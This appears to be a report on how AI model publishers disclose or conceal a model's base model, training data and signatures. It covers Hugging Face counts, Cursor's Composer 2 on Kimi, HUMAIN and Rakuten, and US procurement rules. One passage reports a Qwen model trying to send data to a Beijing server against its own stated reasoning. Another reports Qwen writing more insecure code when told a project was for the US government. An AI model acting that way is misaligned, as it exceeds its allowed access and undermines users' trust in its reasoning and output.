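- 16.7% described technical limitations and 9.8% a safety assessment;
- 13.5% linked to a research paper;
- 0.22% had a description that was more than placeholder text.

Several other fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Publishers often write about intended use on model cards, so the tool probably does not pick up that text. The 0.22% figure may have a similar cause. The figures for licences and datasets are more reliable because they come from tags that a program can read easily.

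A list that a program compiles from a model's page can contain only what the publisher wrote there. Some researchers have therefore built tools that record details during training. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe, records the datasets, software and settings as the model trains, then signs the record. This would make it harder to leave out a dataset later, but the publisher has to choose to run the tool before training starts, and most of the benefit goes to people who later use or build on the model.

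### Which publishers leave the records out

Disclosure differs most clearly by popularity. *When Models Meet Users* and the other broad counts found far less disclosure than the studies of popular models. A study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026) scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded. In Jewitt and colleagues' data, 26% of the models with at least one user "like", together with their ancestors, could be traced to a named dataset, while 7.1% of all models named one themselves. The difference is partly because the 26% also counts datasets named by a model's ancestors.

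The participation rate is much higher when models are weighted by use than when each model counts equally. This may be because good records attract users, or because popular publishers have more time and staff to write them. The customs programme was similar, in that its few members handled half of American imports.

In Jewitt and colleagues' sample, only 1.5% of the models and datasets from major organisations had both a licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of all models and 2.3% of all datasets. Large companies have lawyers who could quickly add this text, so the low rate suggests that nobody whose opinion matters to them is asking for it.

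How a model was adapted affects which records exist. An add-on is useless without its base model, so its publisher has a practical reason to name that model. Someone who trains a complete copy further does not have that reason, which may be why Ajibode and colleagues found this step so often unlabelled. Compressed copies can have good records. Of the 269 parts lists that tied for the top score in Erfan and colleagues' study, many came from compressed or republished versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

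In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) also describes small collectives like these as steering much of what ordinary users can run. If a few repackagers always copied the original record into their own, a large share of users would receive it without any action by the original developers.

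*Task* also matters. The shares below come from adding up the groups in Erfan and colleagues' breakdown of their sample.

| What the model does | Models | Name a dataset | Give a licence | Link to a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text | 82,591 | 38% | 72% | 9% |
| Answers questions about images | 3,090 | 33% | 89% | 26% |
| Generates images from text | 1,648 | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Classifies text | 1,266 | 57% | 71% | 28% |
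| Classifies images | 1,082 | 84% | 93% | 71% |

Developers of image classifiers usually name their training data, probably because they use a few standard public collections and gain credibility by saying so. Developers of image generators name theirs least often. They often train on pictures that belong to other people, and naming the collection could help the owners sue. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern better than laziness does, since developers state a licence for image generators almost as often as for text generators.

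The evidence is weakest on differences between countries, because no published count seems to break disclosure down by where the developer is based. Longpre and colleagues recorded the developer's home country and the disclosure of training data for their sample and released the data, so someone could calculate this breakdown. It would leave out many publishers, because they recorded countries only for organisations, and individuals' models made up about a third of recent downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1% of recent downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

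Publishers of vulnerable models may be less likely to record where their models came from, though the evidence is weak. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that its researchers had flagged as vulnerable to attack, and found that 22.2% declared a base model, compared with 29.6% of all models in Jewitt and colleagues' count. The two studies used different dates and methods, so the gap may mean nothing. When a model's record names its parent, others can check whether the parent was flagged too. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, 57 had a flagged parent. The records of the other 13,212 don't allow this check.

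### What the counts cannot see

Public counts leave out most commercial AI. A 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Longpre and colleagues cite, found that closed models, whose makers don't release the files, account for about 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Outsiders can't tell what internal records a company keeps of such a model. Private copies of open models are also hidden. If a bank downloads a model, trains it on its customers' letters and runs it in its own data centre, its version never appears on Hugging Face. The counts also omit models that publishers have since deleted, and some studies skip models that require users to accept terms first.

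These studies count false and broken tags as disclosure. Jewitt and colleagues found no matching dataset on the site for 2,321 (19%) of the 12,514 different dataset names in the tags of the models they studied. Many of these names probably had spelling mistakes or missing prefixes. None of the studies would detect a publisher who deliberately named the wrong base model, because they compare tags with other tags and do not examine the models themselves. The next section covers cases in which companies concealed a base model.

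A true tag can also mislead. Someone who trains a model further on 5,000 medical notes can correctly list the notes as training data but omit the billions of web pages used to train the base model. Laufer and colleagues point out that developers often release one design in several sizes as separate base models. The Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters therefore appear unrelated in the trees, although anyone who found a fault in one would want to check the other.

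A model's signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking has spread more slowly than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that producers such as Nvidia sign their models, but that operators who download models to run them still have to check the signatures by hand. Red Hat, a business software company, sells a product that can automatically check models an operator has marked for checking. Many users also run a compressed copy that someone else made, which the original signature does not cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem.

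Three-quarters of the signatures on Hugging Face in 2023 were invalid, and the rate was no better in earlier years, which suggests that users rarely checked them. If users had been rejecting models with bad signatures, publishers would have heard about it and fixed the signatures. Outsiders could not easily have checked them because Hugging Face showed only whether a signature had passed the company's own test and did not publish the keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues asked for access to the keys, but the company's engineers declined.

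## Why companies disclose or conceal the origin of their models

Counts of blank fields can't show which publishers are hiding a base model. In 2026, outsiders found that several well-funded companies had launched a model without naming the one they built it on.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding assistant Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. It advertised the model's scores on coding tests but did not mention that it had started from another company's model. Within days, a developer known as Fynn noticed that Cursor's servers labelled the model "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson then confirmed the open-source base, and co-founder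 Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model.

Cursor had a commercial reason to present the model as its own work. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) calls building its own model a strategic necessity for Cursor. Customers and investors would probably have been less impressed by a model adapted from a free download, since any competitor could start from the same files.

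Robinson said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 and Cursor's training for the rest. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, far above the one-third threshold in the European guidelines. Cursor may therefore be one of the few companies that take on a provider's documentation duties by adapting a model, assuming regulators count a coding model as general-purpose.

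Kimi's licence also required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi prominently. Cursor's revenue had passed $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, eight times the revenue threshold. Moonshot could have complained, but it said it was proud to provide the foundation and described an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. It is unclear whether that arrangement waived the credit requirement.

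The exposure did not put off the company's eventual buyer. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in its last funding round. In April, a month after the exposure, SpaceX announced plans to buy it for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in August. Demand for coding tools was rising fast and SpaceX had its own reasons to want the company, so the exposure may have done some damage despite the higher price, but any damage was small compared with the company's growth.

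Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, came out in May. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that it uses the same Kimi base, which Cursor had named after outsiders identified it. Cursor had also published a paper on its training method, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for its additional training, which outsiders could not see, as undisclosed.

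Suspicion alone had not led Cursor to disclose the origin of its models. In November 2025, The Wire China (2025) reported widespread speculation that an earlier Cursor model had a Chinese base, partly because it sometimes switched to Chinese characters. Four months later, Cursor still launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi as its base model.

### Models presented as national achievements

A company has even more reason to hide a foreign base when it sells a model as its country's own. On September 2, 2026, HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". According to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, readers noticed that it had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model released shortly before, had the same figures and nearly the same name.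 Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3.

HUMAIN had trained a smaller model from scratch the year before, with a team of more than 120 AI specialists. For a model twelve times the size, it chose instead to train someone else's model further on its own text.

The Japanese retailer Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March with support from a government programme and described it as the largest high-performance model in Japan. Within hours, developers opened the model's configuration file and found an entry naming DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Huxiu also reports that at least three of the five finalists in South Korea's contest to build a national model used Chinese models.

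Being open about using a foreign model can hurt a company in this market too. Sarvam, an Indian lab that the government backed to build a national model, faced a public backlash after it began openly selling access to DeepSeek's models in November (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

Cursor and Rakuten were caught through labels that they could have deleted. A company that removed such labels and started from a less famous model would be much harder to catch, and few people inspect the files of an obscure model. The known cases therefore show that concealment happens but give little evidence of how common it is.

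### Companies that use a model and companies that sell one

Companies that use Chinese models inside other products have been much more open. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service chatbot. In April 2026, Uber wrote that Uber Eats' search and delivery functions ran on a "Qwen backbone", according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper (Fortune, 2026). Executives at Coinbase and the start-up Lindy have publicly promoted the savings from using Chinese models, according to a story on Slashdot.

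These companies' customers pay for a meal or a place to stay, and few care which model answers their complaint. Investors like to hear about lower costs. In the condition B + D + A > C + L + M, M is the gain from staying free to hide the base model, so it is close to zero for a delivery company. M was large for Cursor and HUMAIN because the model was the product.

Disclosure has since become politically riskier. In April 2026, two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb to ask which Chinese models they used, why they had chosen them and what they had discussed with the Chinese developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees added DoorDash in July, the same month Fang praised Moonshot. The timing may be a coincidence, but other executives could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

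The committees obtained much more detail than the companies had volunteered. According to Constantin, they found that one customised Qwen model handles about 80,000 Airbnb conversations a day, while another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost at once, but that one, built into a larger system, could take up to six months to replace.

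Airbnb now describes its use of these models more cautiously. In November 2026 it said its AI activity ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones, all through American service providers. Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", but gave no timetable. It might have done so anyway, because SpaceX makes its own Grok models and Cursor was already helping to train a much larger model from scratch.

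### Reasons to distrust a Chinese base

Buyers have some technical reasons to want to know whether a product is built on a Chinese model. CBS News describes tests by Hirundo, an Israeli security start-up, in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Tiananmen Square. The consultancy Booz Allen found 130% more security flaws in code written by Qwen when the prompt said the project was for the US government. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to send a scrap of test text to a server in Beijing, even though its written reasoning had ruled out using outside tools.

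Hirundo plans to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen, and Cohere competes with Alibaba, so both gain from alarm about Alibaba's model. Outside researchers thought the Beijing upload was probably a behavior the model had learned in training, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Even if they are right, a customer whose supplier concealed the base model would not know to block such traffic.

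Private buyers have not acted on this distrust in large numbers. CBS News reports that Chinese open models' share of worldwide use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew from under 2% in late 2024 to more than 45% in June 2026.

Public bodies are more sensitive about a model's origin. On September 16, 2026, the website of the Federal Register, which publishes proposed US regulations, had a search tool based on the Chinese model Qwen. The tool disappeared that day, around the time people began posting about it, according to The Straits Times' *US government website used AI search tool from China*. The site's contents were already public and experts saw little security risk, so publicity about the model's origin seems to have been enough to get the tool removed.

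### What a full record would give away

Listing a model's training data reveals more than naming its base model and can expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 for each pirated book. At that rate, a developer that used 100,000 pirated books would owe $300 million. If publishing the list raised the chance of a successful claim by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $3 million. Few developers could earn that much by publishing a fuller record.

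Training data is also a trade secret. Cursor's competitors can download Kimi too, but they don't have the code and practice tasks Cursor used to turn it into Composer. A company that adapts an open model therefore has more reason to hide its data than one that trained its own model from scratch and has other advantages over its competitors.

Some developers may also have trained their models on answers from a competitor's model, a technique called *distillation*. In a joint report, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024 (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). The six allegedly collected billions of tokens (fragments of words) from models such as Claude and GPT. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called the copying allegations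 unfounded.

If the accusation is true, a company that honestly listed its training data would be admitting to the theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Washington could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property this way. The accusation also affects downstream companies, because an American firm that names Kimi as its base is admitting to using a model that the FBI says drew on stolen work.

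Outsiders sometimes see traces of distillation. CNAS (2026) notes that Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 has identified itself as "Claude", and attributes this to training on Claude's output. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because the public web contains many conversations with Claude that a developer could collect without querying Anthropic's model.

A more serious allegation comes from Anthropic, which has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some users' requests to its own model, Claude. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, relays a report in The Information that China's internet regulator questioned executives from several laboratories and then narrowed its inquiry to those two. A provenance record attached to a model's files would not reveal this practice, since the record for Moonshot's Kimi could be accurate even if another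 model wrote the answer.

### Who demands to know a model's origin

The clearest commercial pressure in the United States now comes from federal purchasing.

| Measure | What it would require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and may not buy them, or other companies' services developed with them | Issued in October |
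| House committees' proposal | No Chinese-developed models in federal systems or in work on federal contracts | Recommendation |
| Treasury and White House plan | Companies that use Chinese models must say so on their websites | Under discussion, according to Reuters' sources |

The order on DeepSeek gives suppliers a reason to want records from model publishers. Suppose a contractor has built a document-search service on a model from Hugging Face whose publisher left the base-model field blank. The contractor can't safely promise a federal agency that nobody used DeepSeek to develop the model, so it has a reason to switch to one with a complete record. The conflict-minerals law gave miners a similar reason to tag their ore.

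A supplier that knows it used DeepSeek can rebuild its product, give up federal customers or lie, but a knowingly false statement to a federal buyer can lead to prosecution for fraud. Some suppliers will struggle to interpret "developed using DeepSeek", which could cover a model that was trained partly on DeepSeek's answers but contains none of its files.

Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes the House committees' wider proposal, which would extend the ban from one developer's models to all models from a whole country. Contractors would then need to know every earlier model that each of their models was built from, whereas now they only need to rule out that one developer's models.

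The website plan would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, mainly to discourage that use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials see the plan as a way to apply pressure without new restrictions, and that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The plan would apply to companies that use AI models, such as Airbnb. A company that bought a finished product could unknowingly file an incorrect statement if the supplier had hidden which model it was built on.

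A separate change in January 2026 weakened a more general incentive to keep good records. The White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew its requirement that software suppliers sign a standard form on their security practices before selling to federal agencies. The form had included a promise to track, as far as feasible, where outside code came from. Each agency now decides what to ask for, so a supplier can no longer satisfy the whole government with one statement, and some agencies may ask for nothing. The form never specifically asked which base model an AI model was built from, so its withdrawal did not remove a specific duty to report a model's ancestry.

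Licences entitle the developers of popular base models to credit, but they matter less than they should because Chinese developers have mostly wanted their models to spread. Huxiu argues that these developers give up fees to make their models the standard, and sometimes help foreign partners present the results as home-grown. Moonshot's warm response to Cursor fits that account.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that expects payment from large users has a reason to find out who they are, so it may start to enforce the requirement to name the base model.

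Hosting sites put little pressure on companies to disclose a model's origin, since Hugging Face leaves the base-model field optional. A stricter rule would have caught careless publishers at most. It would not have affected Composer 2, which Cursor sold through its own product.

Companies also have private reasons to keep records. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises businesses to list the source, version, licence and file fingerprints of every model they run, so that they can replace one quickly if a security flaw or a new law requires it. DoorDash already checks its model files against cryptographic fingerprints. These records cost little and help the companies that keep them, but companies have no obligation to show them to anyone else.

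### Whether a documented model sells for more

The three large companies that the House committees questioned all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility, and none mentioned documented origin (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The sample is small and the companies were answering politicians, but that audience gave them a strong reason to stress a model's origin if they could.

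The price gap between American and Chinese models makes a modest premium for provenance records hard to detect. Uren cites the committees' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A business that spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model might pay up to $3 million for the same use of an American one. If buyers were willing to pay 10% more for a full provenance record, that would add only $10,000 to the Chinese model's bill.

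Buyers of the expensive American models pay for better answers, support and a supplier they can sue. The price gap isn't evidence that they pay extra for good records, because many of these models are closed and their makers publish little about the training data.

Measuring the premium would require selling the same model with and without a record. A service such as OpenRouter could show a random half of its business customers a signed record naming the model's base and training data, and the others a blank field, at the same price and speed. If 10% of customers chose the model without the record and 11% with it, the service would need about 14,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To estimate the record's value in money, it could offer a third group the undocumented version at a discount. If a 5% discount attracted as many extra customers as the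 record did, the record would be worth 5% of the price.

The test would need to cover both American and Chinese base models, since a record that names Kimi could reduce demand while one that names an American model could raise it. If the test pooled the results, the effects could cancel out and wrongly suggest that customers ignore records. Results from software developers who switch models in minutes might not apply to a hospital that signs a five-year contract. For buyers like that, researchers could ask purchasing staff to choose between hypothetical contracts that differ in price, accuracy and documentation, though people tend to spend hypothetical money more freely than real money.

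### Why chips are easier to tie to a record

A chip's owner needs money and skill to fake its location, and the method works reliably only over a few hundred kilometres. Concealing which model a new one was built from takes much less money and skill. A developer can delete the original model's name from a configuration file in a minute, or spend a day rewriting the small program that loads the model to remove every mention of the original.

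An auditor who compares sales with inventories may notice that a smuggled chip is missing, but copying a model leaves no such gap. The House committees warn that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products, which makes the resulting versions far harder to trace than equipment. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* similarly notes that officials can stop hardware at a port but have no equivalent checkpoint for files.

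Anyone can download a published model such as HUMAIN M3 and test it next year with better methods, whereas a chip that was in Shenzhen last month may leave no evidence that it was there. A developer that publishes a model and lies about its origin therefore runs a lasting risk of being caught. Cursor avoided most of that risk by keeping Composer on its own servers.

Nvidia can refuse next year's chips to a neocloud that won't report where its chips are, but no company has that kind of leverage over models. A developer that has downloaded Kimi needs nothing more from Moonshot. Companies that run models for others, such as Fireworks, have some influence because they can see which base model a customer is using and could require the customer to name it as a condition of service. But a customer that objected could move to another host or buy its own servers.

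Open models may become less freely available. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models and supplied them only under contract, they could require customers to disclose the base model and cut off those that refused.
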